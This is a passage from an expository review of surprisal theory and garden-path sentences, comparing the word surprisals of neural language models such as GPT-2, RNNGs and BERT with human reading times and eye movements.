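surprisal = −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits

In the control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", only the second parse is possible, so its weight is 1. The probability of "remained" is therefore 0.2, and its surprisal is −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. The garden-path effect is the difference between the two sentences' surprisals, 4.32 bits. This equals −log₂ 0.05, where 0.05 is the weight of the correct parse in the ambiguous sentence.

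The match is exact because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

−log₂ (0.05 × 0.2) = −log₂ 0.05 − log₂ 0.2 = 4.32 + 2.32

The 2.32 bits also occur in the control, so they cancel out. The predicted effect depends only on how much weight the correct parse had just before "remained", provided the word is impossible under the wrong parse and equally probable under the correct one in both sentences. The effect is 1 bit if that weight is 0.5 and 7.64 bits if it is 0.005.

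Levy's calculation gives the same total. The complete sentences that continue with "remained" had a combined probability of 0.01 and now have a combined probability of 1, so each has become 100 times more probable, and log₂ 100 is 6.64. If we ignore the words and look only at the two parses, the probability of the correct parse has gone from 0.05 to 1, a factor of 20, and log₂ 20 is 4.32. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) describes the general case, in which surprisal is the change in belief about the structure plus the surprisal that the word still has once the reader knows the structure.

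In surprisal theory, each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time, whichever part it comes from. After "The dog chased the", "table" is more surprising than "cat", but both are nouns in the same position and should change the reader's beliefs about the structure in much the same way. If "table" has 4.32 bits more surprisal than "cat", it should slow the reader exactly as much as the garden path above. When Hale used every grammar rule found in his newspaper sample, surprisal was 12.9 bits at "resigned" in the garden-path sentence and 11.9 at "banker", an ordinary noun near its beginning. A sample of 500 sentences probably exaggerates the surprisal of such nouns, but on these figures "banker" should be almost as hard to read as "resigned".

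### One mechanism and one price

Surprisal theory explains easy and difficult sentences in the same way, which is part of its appeal. Psycholinguists already knew that people read "stamp" quickly in "He mailed the letter without a stamp", where it is highly predictable. The theory uses predictability to explain both this and the difficulty of "fell" in the horse sentence. Any clue that changes the probability of a parse, such as the unsuitable subject in "The evidence examined", can also change the difficulty of the words that follow. A word that fits both parses receives probability from both, so an ambiguity that is never resolved need not slow the reader down. This agrees with the results of van Gompel and colleagues on such sentences.

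Levy also used probability to explain why "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew" is a worse garden path than "As the author wrote the book grew." The explanation does not assume that readers become more attached to the wrong parse the longer they hold it, though the effect seems to suggest this. Levy pointed out that long noun phrases are more often objects than subjects. In a parsed collection of American English, objects averaged 4.20 words and subjects 1.87. The extra words are therefore evidence that "the book describing Babylon" is an object, and a reader who uses this evidence will find "grew" more surprising.

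The theory also predicts the size of the garden-path effect. Once a grammar or language model has supplied the probabilities, researchers only need to estimate how much reading time each bit adds. They can do this from ordinary sentences, without using any reading times from garden-path sentences. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, for instance, the 4.32 bits above would add about 17 milliseconds. Rules such as minimal attachment predict which sentence will be harder but not by how much. Huang and colleagues later tested the theory's predictions of size and found that the real effects were much larger.

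Surprisal theory predicts reading times from word probabilities alone, so two models that assign the same probabilities make the same predictions, even if one builds trees and the other does not. Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because, in this theory, sentence structure can affect difficulty only by changing the probability of a word. Researchers can therefore test the theory with GPT-2, which produces no explicit parses. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object that the theory encourages researchers to ignore how differently the models work.

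### Support from ordinary text

If each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, then reading time should rise equally whenever a word's probability falls to a tenth of its value, whether from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 0.00001 to 0.000001. A simpler theory is that readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time when they guess wrong. Average reading time would then depend on probability itself rather than its logarithm, and the drop from 0.00001 to 0.000001 should make practically no difference, since readers would almost never guess either word.

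Smith and Levy (2013) compared these predictions in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, using two datasets. One contained the eye movements of ten people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text. The other contained self-paced reading times from 35 students who read short passages of American English. They estimated each word's probability mainly from the two words before it, then fitted a curve relating probability to reading time without assuming its shape in advance. In both datasets, reading time rose linearly with surprisal, from almost certain words to words with a probability of one in a million.

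The total slowdown was nearly the same with both methods, but its timing differed. In the eye-movement data, it began on the unexpected word and continued on the next. In self-paced reading, there was little or no effect on the word itself, and the slowdown was spread over the three words after it.

Smith and Levy also offered a reason for the logarithm, which assumes that the mind processes a word in small pieces and handles predictable pieces faster. The probability of the word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the ones before, while the processing time is the sum of their times. A logarithm turns a product into a sum. They proved that as the pieces get smaller, the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability, almost regardless of how probability affects the time for a single piece.

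A much larger analysis reached the same conclusion. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) combined six English datasets, totalling more than 2.2 million data points, and took word probabilities from five language models. The researchers fitted curves to part of the data and tested them on the rest. Overall, a linear relationship between surprisal and reading time predicted the new data better than a linear relationship with probability, or any of the curves that rose more steeply or less steeply with surprisal. With probabilities from the two largest models, GPT-J and GPT-3, a steeper curve did better, but those models predicted reading times worse overall than the small version of GPT-2.

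The main evidence against a logarithmic effect came from a 2021 self-paced reading experiment by Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg. Using specially written sentences, they found that reading time depended on probability itself rather than its logarithm. Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data with probabilities from GPT-2 and found that a logarithmic effect fitted better. Buggy and colleagues repeated the experiment with eye tracking and also found a logarithmic effect (*Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, 2026).

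### Why ordinary text is a weak test

This evidence reveals little about garden paths, because Smith and Levy used a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. At "fell", those two words are "the barn" both in "The horse raced past the barn fell" and in the control "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". The model therefore gives "fell" the same probability in each sentence and predicts no garden-path effect. Such a model can still predict reading times for newspaper text well, because nearby words are usually the best guide to the next one.

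Difficult structures are rare in ordinary text, so the slowdown per bit of surprisal measured there mostly reflects unexpected vocabulary. Shain and colleagues leave open whether a bit slows readers equally when it comes from a change of parse. They argue that surprisal is an important cause of difficulty but not necessarily the only one, and they mention garden paths as a possible exception. The evidence from ordinary text is also observational. Researchers can adjust for word length and frequency, but an improbable word may also be harder to fit into the meaning of the sentence, and a correlation with reading time cannot fully separate the two effects.

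### Object relative clauses

Levy's paper already included a section on findings that the theory could not easily explain. The best known concerns relative clauses:

- Subject relative: "The reporter who sent the photographer to the editor hoped for a good story."
- Object relative: "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a good story."

In the first sentence the reporter sends the photographer, and in the second the photographer sends the reporter. People find object relatives harder, and at first surprisal theory seems to explain why. Hale counted 721 object relatives among 5,489 relative clauses in a parsed collection of texts, or about 13 per cent. Readers should therefore expect a subject relative after "who" and have more trouble when they get an object relative.

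Surprisal predicts difficulty at the wrong word. "The photographer" is the first sign of an object relative, so the surprise should come there. In Hale's small grammar, "you" has a surprisal of 4.53 bits in "the man who you saw", while the following "saw" has none. By the time readers reach "sent" in the longer example, they already know that a verb must come, so it should be easier than "sent" in the subject relative. But in experiments by Daniel Grodner, Edward Gibson and colleagues, people read "the photographer" quickly and slowed down at "sent". Gibson's memory-based theory predicts this, because at "sent" the reader has to connect the verb to "the reporter", several words back, and longer connections are harder to make.

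Surprisal theory might still explain the data if the surprise at "the photographer" spills over and slows reading only on the next word. Grodner and Gibson's 2005 experiment can test this because it included sentences with extra words before the verb, such as "The administrator who the nurse from the clinic supervised". Spillover from "the nurse" should slow people down at "from the clinic", but they read those words quickly. They read "supervised" significantly more slowly when the insertion was longer, as in "who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised". Surprisal theory predicts faster reading there, because the extra words give the reader more information about the upcoming verb.

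In German, where the verb often comes at the end of a clause, extra words before the verb can help people read it faster. In an experiment by Lars Konieczny, people took 514 milliseconds to read the final verb in the German for "He escorted the delegate", 477 when "to the lectern" came before the verb and 463 when the phrase was "to the large lectern". Levy's grammar gave the verb surprisals of 15.99, 15.41 and 15.35 bits, which fall in the same order. Once a reader has seen where the delegate went, another phrase of that kind is unlikely, so the verb becomes more probable. A theory based only on the difficulty of connecting distant words predicts that the extra words will make the verb harder to read.

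Levy suggested that surprisal may account for much of the difficulty of individual words, and that readers may have additional difficulty when they must retrieve a distant phrase, as in a relative clause. He did not work out such a theory, but it would give up the claim that unexpectedness is the only source of difficulty. Reanalysis could then be another source. The only way to tell whether it is needed is to compare the size of the garden-path effect with how much each bit of surprisal slows ordinary reading.

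## Are neural language models surprised at the same words as people?

A language model can supply the probabilities for surprisal theory only if it gives low probabilities to the words that surprise people. Smith and Levy's model, which uses only the previous two words, does not do this in the horse sentence. Since 2018 researchers have run psycholinguistic experiments on neural networks to find out whether they do better. In this work, a model is called "surprised" at a word if it gave that word a low probability.

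### Running an experiment on a model

The experimenter gives the network a garden-path sentence and its control, records the surprisal of the disambiguating word in each, and takes the difference. If several words disambiguate the sentence, as in "would be changed", the experimenter adds up or averages their surprisals. A trained network gives the same surprisals every time it processes a sentence, so it has no equivalent of the variation between readers. The experimenter instead tests whether the difference is consistent across sets of sentences, usually 20 to 30. The experimenter can also clear the network's memory before each sentence, which makes fillers unnecessary. But one network amounts to one participant, so conclusions about networks in general require several networks with different designs and training texts.

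Van Schijndel and Linzen (2018) ran one of the first such tests in *Modeling garden path effects without explicit hierarchical syntax*. They gave six models the NP/S and NP/Z sentences, 20 of each, from the reading experiment by Grodner and colleagues. Three of the models contained an explicit grammar learned from newspaper text in which the structure of every sentence was marked. The other three were recurrent neural networks trained on plain text. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and after each word updates a fixed-length list of numbers, which is its only record of the sentence so far. It has no built-in representation of phrases or clauses.

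All six models gave the disambiguating words higher surprisal in the garden-path sentences than in the controls, though they predicted too small a slowdown. The best recurrent network, trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, was practically indistinguishable from the best grammar-based model (p = 0.98). A model therefore doesn't need a built-in grammar to show higher surprisal at the disambiguating words. However, only a short phrase such as "the instructor" separates the ambiguous verb from the disambiguating words in these sentences, so a network might succeed just by learning which short strings of words are common.

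### What explicit trees might add

A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) has phrases built into its design. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) explains that at each step, the model opens a phrase, produces a word or closes a phrase. For "The hungry cat meows", it opens a sentence, opens a noun phrase, produces "The", "hungry" and "cat", and closes the noun phrase. It then opens a verb phrase, produces "meows", and closes the verb phrase and the sentence. Closing a phrase combines its contents into a single item. Multiplying the probabilities of all the actions gives the joint probability of the words and the tree. To get the probability of the words alone, the experimenter adds up the joint probabilities for the possible trees, in practice only the most probable ones.

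Dyer and colleagues considered purely sequential models unsuitable for language in principle, because the relationships among words depend on nested structure more than on word order. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, "are" agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Once an RNNG has closed the subject phrase, it treats that phrase as a single item right before the verb, however many words the phrase contains. An RNNG also explicitly records every clause it has opened and not yet closed, whereas a plain recurrent network has to learn to track open clauses. But an RNNG has to learn from parsed text, which is much scarcer than plain text.

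*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) compared an RNNG with three recurrent networks. The RNNG learned from about a million words of parsed newspaper text. A small recurrent network learned from the same text without the parse trees, so a difference between these two should reflect the trees rather than the amount of text. The other two learned from far more plain text, one from about 800 million words of news and the other from 90 million words of Wikipedia.

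### Keeping track of an unfinished clause

In one experiment, Futrell and colleagues used 23 sentences without garden paths, such as "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office", where "As" means that a main clause has to follow. They compared these with versions that lacked "As", the main clause or both. If a model keeps track of the need for a main clause, "As" should make that clause less surprising and a full stop after "textbook" more surprising. All four models showed the first effect, but only the RNNG and the Wikipedia network showed the second. The news network did not, although it had learned from the most text.

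For the NP/Z ambiguity, they used 32 sets of sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Each set varied whether a comma followed the first verb and whether that verb could take an object. "Struggled" cannot take one, so after "When the dog struggled", "the vet" has to begin a new clause, with or without a comma. If a model has learned this, the comma should make less difference after "struggled" than after "scratched". The model also has to retain the information about the verb over the six words before "took off" to use it there.

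The 29 sets of MV/RR sentences varied the form of the verb. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", "brought" looks like the main verb. "Given" in the same position can only be a participle, so adding "who was" before "given" should help less than adding it before "brought".

| | Wikipedia network | News network | RNNG | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in words | 90 million | 800 million | 1 million, parsed | 1 million |
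| "As" makes a main clause less surprising | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "As" makes a full stop more surprising | yes | no | yes | no |
| A comma makes "took off" less surprising | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The comma matters less after "struggled" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Who was" makes "tripped" less surprising | yes, by 3.6 bits | yes, by 1.9 bits | yes, by 2.8 bits | yes, by 0.3 bits |
| "Who was" matters less with "given" | yes | yes | yes | no |

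The trees helped. With the same million words, the RNNG's effect in the MV/RR sentences was about nine times that of the small network. But the Wikipedia network had a still larger effect without any trees. The RNNG was also not reliably sensitive to whether a verb takes an object. A million words contain few examples of most verbs, and trees do not make up for that lack. Futrell and colleagues concluded that a model needs either trees or a lot of text to learn the broad structure of sentences, but needs a lot of text to learn how individual words behave.

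An earlier study, *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018), tested the two larger networks on the subject nouns over which Ferreira and Clifton had disagreed with Trueswell and colleagues. It compared "The witness examined by the lawyer" with "The evidence examined by the lawyer". In the Wikipedia network, leaving out "that was" raised the surprisal of "by the lawyer" more after "witness" than after "evidence", as would be expected of a reader who uses meaning early. The difference was small, and it was not significant in the news network.

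The networks also differed from people. Replacing "brought" with "given" makes the sentence unambiguous, but leaving out "who was" still raised surprisal at "tripped" in the RNNG and the two larger networks. They apparently treated the participle as only a weak sign of a relative clause.

The mismatch between models and people was clearer for the length of the ambiguous phrase. People have more trouble with "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew" than with a version in which "describing Babylon in ancient times" modifies "the author" instead of "the book". In the Wikipedia network and the small network, the longer phrase made the garden-path effect smaller. In the other two models it made no reliable difference. Levy had attributed the human pattern to long noun phrases being objects more often than subjects. This tendency is present in any large collection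 of text, so a model that had learned it should have shown the human pattern. Either these networks had not learned it or the human effect has another cause.

### A standard test

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, turned such experiments into a standard test. Their 34 sets of materials, known as test suites, are available through a platform called SyntaxGym. Six of them are about garden paths: two use the MV/RR ambiguity and four the NP/Z ambiguity. One NP/Z item is "As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm". A model passes it only if all of the following hold:

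- "remained" is less surprising when a comma follows "crossed";
- "remained" is less surprising when "drifted", which takes no object, replaces "crossed";
- the comma makes less difference after "drifted" than after "crossed".

Another version gives the verb its own object ("crossed the sea the waters remained"), and harder versions lengthen the subject to "the waters of the Atlantic Ocean". A model whose surprisals were randomly ordered would pass fewer than a quarter of the items.

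The largest version of GPT-2 scored close to perfect on five suites, three of them garden-path suites, and the extra words did not lower its scores. GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of network that can draw on every earlier word directly instead of relying on one running summary. RNNGs again did well for the amount of text they were trained on. With at most 42 million words, they scored about as well on average as the Wikipedia network. Across the models that Hu and colleagues trained themselves, the type of network mattered more than the amount of text. But the scores depend only on which surprisals are higher, so a model can pass every item with effects far smaller than people's.

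Syntax trees can also make a model less like a human reader. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (2024) describes a Transformer trained to follow the grammatical links between words. It may have become less sensitive to ambiguous participles, which can mislead human readers, because its training directed it to the subject noun when it predicted the main verb.

The evidence from outside English is more mixed. In Mandarin, a classifier is a word that accompanies a noun and has to suit it. If the next noun does not suit the classifier, a relative clause has probably begun, and the matching noun will come later. In *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021), neural models on average showed the expected effect of this clue when the relative clause modified the object of the sentence, but they did poorly when it modified the subject.

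### Models that see the rest of the sentence

All these experiments used left-to-right models. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared two such models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2-medium, with three two-sided models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences (41 NP/Z, 35 NP/S and 24 MV/RR). Two-sided models have no surprisal in the usual sense, so for these they calculated a pseudo-surprisal by hiding one word at a time and taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the hidden word, given the rest of the sentence.

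The average garden-path effect was 3.09 in the left-to-right models and 1.32 in the two-sided ones. The gap was widest in the NP/Z sentences, at 6.18 against 2.51, and small and unreliable in the MV/RR sentences. The NP/Z effects of the individual models were:

| Model | Direction | Mean NP/Z effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | left to right | 6.50 |
| GPT-2 | left to right | 5.86 |
| RoBERTa | two-sided | 4.33 |
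| BERT | two-sided | 3.33 |
| DeBERTa | two-sided | −0.15 |

DeBERTa accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the two-sided average for NP/Z sentences would be 3.83. The version in this study learned mainly to detect replaced words rather than to fill in hidden ones, so its pseudo-surprisals may mean little. Baitalik and Datta also warn that surprisal and pseudo-surprisal are not on the same scale. They excluded two other left-to-right models because repeated values suggested a scoring fault, so the only left-to-right models left were two versions of GPT-2.

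The difference is still in the expected direction. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the last three words strongly suggest a verb of motion. They make "ran" less surprising to BERT, but a person reaching "ran" has not read them yet. However, seeing the whole sentence does not guarantee the right interpretation. In *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023) found that models of this family did relatively poorly on some comprehension questions about garden-path sentences.

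Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, made two-sided models process sentences in order by running them again from the first word each time a new word was added. Such a model processes "The professor noticed the grant" before it receives "gained", and can then change its representation of "the grant". A left-to-right network such as GPT-2 cannot revise its representation of an earlier word. In this respect, the repeated runs are more like a person rereading the sentence than GPT-2's processing is, but each run starts with no information from the previous parse.

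### Does surprise reveal a parse?

Futrell and colleagues reasoned that a garden-path effect shows that the model had represented a structure for the sentence, which the disambiguating word contradicted. The alternative is that the model has only learned which word sequences are common and does not parse sentences.

The simplest form of this alternative is easy to test. Hu and colleagues included a model that predicts each word from the four before it. It has the same weakness as Smith and Levy's model, so it gives "found" the same surprisal in "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" as in the version with "who was kicked". Across all 34 suites, its scores never rose much above chance.

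A neural network can learn patterns over longer distances. For example, it might learn that sentences with "who was" near the beginning usually contain another verb later on. This pattern would make "found" less surprising after "who was" even if the network did not parse the sentence, so the experiments also vary the verb. The pattern would help equally with "forgotten" and "kicked", but only "kicked" can be mistaken for the main verb. If "who was" reduces the surprise at "found" more in sentences with "kicked", the network must be combining it with information about the verb's form. Extra words before the disambiguating word make memorised phrases less useful.

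These controls do not rule out every statistical shortcut. The difference between the verbs could partly reflect familiar combinations of words, since "crossed the waters" is a common kind of phrase and "drifted the waters" is not. Made-up words would be a stricter control. Maudslay and Cotterell used them in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) to separate syntax from meaning, though they were testing methods for finding syntax in a network's internal states rather than its surprisals. Statistics and parsing are also not entirely separate, since Hale's grammar itself used probabilities. The important question is whether information about the open clause affects the network's predictions across different words and over long distances. The results with "As" are better evidence of this than the garden-path effect alone.

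Even if a network represents parses, it can show a garden-path effect while favouring the correct one. Under the simplifying assumptions of the worked example for "remained", the effect equals −log₂ of the weight on the correct parse. An effect of 3.6 bits then corresponds to a weight of about 0.08, but an effect of 0.3 bits corresponds to about 0.81, so the model would have favoured the correct parse all along. This is unlikely to explain the small network's small effect, because the network was not reliably sensitive to the difference between "brought" and "given". It probably hardly registered the structure.

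A model's predictions before the disambiguating word help to separate these cases. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Hanna and Mueller compared the probabilities that Pythia-70m, a small Transformer, assigned to "was" and to punctuation that fits the wrong parse. In NP/Z and MV/RR sentences, the model favoured the punctuation, as a misled reader would. After NP/S beginnings such as "The guitarist knew the song", it favoured "was", the continuation that fits the correct parse.

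Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, tested how models continue a sentence after the disambiguating words. One of their 30 items begins "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay" and continues "that the bill". These last words show that "that he had arranged to pay" identifies the builder and that "that the bill" begins the householder's message. A model that parses this correctly should continue with something like "was fair". Cao and Schuler generated 50 continuations per item from models in five families, including GPT-2 and Llama-2. The larger the model, the less often it completed the sentence grammatically. A typical failure was "in two weeks", as though the householder had arranged to pay the bill.

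They took this as evidence against the view that the models maintain explicit syntactic structure. But they also found that larger models more often treat a contradictory word as a typing error. Given "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical continuation, larger models more often carried on as if the "that" were not there. A model might therefore have a parse of the garden-path sentence and keep it by ignoring the "that" that contradicts it. People might do the same with such a difficult sentence, but the study has no human continuations for comparison. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence of a parse. It decoded partial parses from GPT-2's internal states and shifted the model's predictions by editing those states, though the effects were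 small.

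## Do language models predict how much people slow down?

A language model that gives "remained" a higher surprisal in "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" than in the control sentence correctly predicts that people slow down there, but surprisal theory also predicts by how much. If each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time, the extra bits at "remained" should account for all the extra time people spend there. Researchers have tested this with self-paced reading, eye tracking, and a task in which people choose each next word, and the models have mostly predicted far too small a slowdown. In eye tracking, however, when readers' eyes move straight on from the disambiguating word, they slow down by about as much as the models predict.

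### From bits to milliseconds

The test relies on the ordinary filler sentences that people read in the same experiment as the garden-path sentences. It has four steps:

1. Compute the surprisal of every word in the fillers, and fit a regression model to estimate how many milliseconds each extra bit adds to reading time. The regression model also allows for a word's length, frequency and position.
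2. Compute how much higher the surprisal of the disambiguating word is in the garden-path sentence than in the control.
3. Multiply this difference by the milliseconds per bit. The result is the predicted garden-path effect.
4. Compare the prediction with how much the same readers actually slowed down.

Because of spillover, the first step estimates a separate slowdown for a word and for each of the next few words. In the self-paced reading data of Huang and colleagues, one extra bit of GPT-2 surprisal added 1.12 milliseconds on both the word itself and the next word, 0.58 on the second word after it and 0.24 on the third.

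Timkey, Dillon and Linzen work through a simplified version for the MV/RR sentences, using a round figure of 2 milliseconds per bit. GPT-2's surprisal at the disambiguation is about 4 bits higher in the garden-path sentences than in the controls:

4 bits × 2 milliseconds per bit = 8 milliseconds

People took more than 300 milliseconds longer over the disambiguating word and the two words after it, nearly 40 times the prediction. Without rounding, the separate figures for those three words add up to 2.82 milliseconds per bit, which raises the prediction only to about 11 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond slowdown would take 150 extra bits, so "remained" would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in the control.

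Estimating the time per bit from the filler sentences makes this a real test. An estimate fitted to the garden-path sentences themselves could take whatever value made the predicted average slowdown match the observed one.

### Too small, and in the wrong order

Prasad and Linzen, in *How much harder are hard garden-path sentences than easy ones?*, aimed to measure the difference between NP/Z and NP/S sentences precisely enough to test such predictions. They reported that disambiguation was more than twice as hard in the NP/Z sentences, a larger difference than surprisal predicted. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, give the average slowdowns as 28 milliseconds for NP/Z and 15 for NP/S, slightly less than two to one. These averages came from 224 people who read the sentences of Grodner and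 colleagues online. For the MV/RR ambiguity, van Schijndel and Linzen used data from another 73 people, who slowed down by an average of 22 milliseconds.

They took surprisals from two recurrent networks. The first was the Wikipedia network that Futrell and colleagues had tested. Sentences in Wikipedia average 27 words, so its training data may have contained more complicated structures than most readers encounter, which would lower its surprisals for garden paths. The second network was therefore trained on soap opera dialogue, where sentences average nine words. The two networks predicted slowdowns of about the same size, which were too small in all three constructions.

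The networks also predicted a slightly larger effect in NP/S sentences than in NP/Z sentences, whereas people find NP/Z sentences harder. This error in order is more damaging than the error in size, which could come from underestimating the time per bit. Correcting that estimate would enlarge every prediction by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

Van Schijndel and Linzen checked two possible faults in the networks. One was that the networks could not produce high enough surprisals. They estimated that a 28-millisecond effect requires about 14 extra bits, and therefore a surprisal of around 18 bits at the disambiguating word. The networks gave some ordinary filler words even higher surprisals, so they could produce values that high.

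The other possibility was that the networks had missed the ambiguity. Van Schijndel and Linzen tested this by adding up the probabilities of all possible next words for each part of speech, at the point just before the disambiguating word. In the control sentences, the Wikipedia network gave a high probability to verbs. In the garden-path sentences, it favoured continuations that fit the wrong parse, such as a full stop after "The soldiers warned about the dangers". The network was misled, as readers are, but its surprisal at the verb still corresponded to only a small delay.

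They also tried two other measures based on a network's predictions: its uncertainty about the next word, and how much each word reduces that uncertainty. Both did worse than surprisal and usually predicted either no garden-path effect or one in the wrong direction.

### Sentences with no correct parse

The shortfall also occurs in ungrammatical sentences. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) adapted sixteen of Hu and colleagues' test suites. One contained MV/RR garden paths, and the others mainly compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, such as "The lawyers next to the mayor is very organized".

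Their participants did a maze task. At each step two words appear side by side, and the reader chooses the one that continues the sentence. The time taken to choose shows how hard the word was, with less spillover than in self-paced reading. Normally the wrong option is a real word that doesn't fit, but at an ungrammatical word neither option would fit. Wilcox and colleagues therefore used an invented word, such as "bliffor", as the wrong option there and told people to choose the real one. About a quarter of the other choices also included invented words, so that seeing one would not give away a critical word. Thirty people read each item.

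People and models did about equally well if only the direction of the effects counts. People were slower at the ungrammatical word more often than chance in 13 of the 16 suites, and three of the four models tended to score best on the suites where people were most consistent. But the models predicted slowdowns that were too small. The average gap between predicted and actual slowdowns was 95 milliseconds for GPT-2, the best of the four models, and 126 for the worst.

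The time per bit was much higher here than in self-paced reading, at 12 milliseconds for GPT-2. Wilcox and colleagues also included the ungrammatical words when they estimated it, which should have helped the models. When they left those words out, the predictions were wrong by an average of 163 milliseconds in grammatical sentences and 244 in ungrammatical ones. They calculated that the models would match people if either the surprisal of the ungrammatical words or the time per bit were a little under ten times as large.

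No reanalysis can make "The lawyers next to the mayor is very organized" grammatical. The slowdown that language models fail to predict therefore can't all come from successfully rebuilding a parse, though readers may spend some of that time trying.

### The same readers on every construction

In the experiments on garden paths, the MV/RR sentences had different readers from the other two kinds, and there were too few readers to rank the three constructions reliably. To fix both problems, Huang and colleagues designed their dataset of 2,000 readers, the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing (SAP) Benchmark. Every participant read every construction, which produced about 8,000 readings for each condition. The table gives the slowdown on the word after the disambiguating or ungrammatical verb, where most of the effects were largest.

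| Construction | Average slowdown | Individual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 202 ms | All had an effect, most of them around 200 ms |
| NP/Z | 150 ms | All had an effect, from 59 to 258 ms |
| NP/S | 64 ms | About two thirds had a clear effect |
| Agreement error | 57 ms | All had an effect, of similar size |

For the MV/RR sentences, GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 7.1 milliseconds and the Wikipedia network predicted 6.6. The observed slowdown was about ten times the prediction in the NP/S sentences and seven times in the agreement errors.

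The size of the shortfall depends partly on the experiment. The MV/RR effect here averages more than 100 milliseconds per word over three words, compared with 22 in the earlier data. Huang and colleagues suspect that their effects were larger because participants had little chance to adapt to any one construction. The "nearly 40 times" figure therefore applies to unpractised readers and is not a fixed ratio between people and GPT-2.

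People slowed down most on MV/RR sentences, less on NP/Z and least on NP/S, but both models predicted slowdowns of about the same size for all three. Multiplying GPT-2's predictions by ten would fit the NP/S sentences, but it would predict a slowdown of only about 70 milliseconds for the MV/RR sentences, where people slowed by 202 milliseconds.

The agreement errors use the same verbs as the NP/Z sentences, so they show how much an improbable word slows people when no reanalysis can help. These verbs slowed people by 57 milliseconds in the agreement errors and by 150 milliseconds in the garden paths, which suggests that well over half of the NP/Z effect comes from something other than a reaction to an unlikely verb. The comparison is imperfect, though, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, readers may have dismissed the agreement errors as typing mistakes and moved on.

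Huang and colleagues also asked whether surprisal identifies the hardest sentences within a construction. To estimate how much of the variation between sentences was real, they split the readers into two random halves. The sentences that were hard for one half were mostly hard for the other, with a reliability above 0.8 in all three garden-path constructions. Surprisal explained about half of this real variation in the NP/S sentences and less in the others. The plausibility of the wrong reading and the words that usually follow the verb didn't fully explain it either, so nobody yet knows why one NP/Z sentence slows readers four times as much as another.

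By contrast, predictions that used surprisal fitted the reading times of individual filler words well, but predictions from word length, frequency and position alone fitted almost as well. A model's success on ordinary text can therefore depend little on its surprisals.

Surprisal theory also failed on a milder ambiguity. In "Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything", the singular verb "decides" shows that the relative clause describes the executive. In "the executives of the assistant who decides", it describes the assistant. If both nouns are singular, "decides" fits either parse, so surprisal theory predicts that it will be easier to read than in the other two versions. But people slowed down only when the clause described the more distant noun, by 27 milliseconds. Late closure predicts this pattern, because readers who follow it attach the clause to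 the nearer noun and have trouble when that is wrong. Van Gompel and colleagues had found that readers of similar sentences had difficulty whichever noun the clause described. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may commit to one parse more readily when they expect demanding questions about the sentence.

### When the eyes move on and when they go back

Self-paced reading gives one time per word, so it doesn't show whether the reader stopped to work out what went wrong. Timkey and colleagues separated the two cases by tracking people's eye movements as they read the SAP sentences. They tested 424 people at four American universities and kept 368, after excluding those who often answered questions about the fillers wrongly or blinked too much.

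To give surprisal theory the best chance, they tried 409 sets of surprisal estimates. These came from the four sizes of GPT-2 and from Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at many stages of training. They also used recurrent networks, RNNGs that kept between one and 1,000 parses, and models that randomly forget some of the earlier words, as a person might. For each set, they estimated the effect of one bit of surprisal on each measure of eye movements in the filler sentences, then used that estimate to predict the effects in the garden-path sentences.

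The table gives the difference between garden-path sentences and controls, averaged over the three constructions, and the largest difference that any model predicted.

| Measure | What it records | People | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Time on the word during the first visit, if the eyes then move on | 17 ms longer | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Regressions out | Share of first visits that end with a jump back | 92% higher | 8% (Pythia) |
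| Regressive gaze duration | Time on the word during the first visit, if the eyes then jump back | 51 ms longer | 6 ms (GPT-2) |
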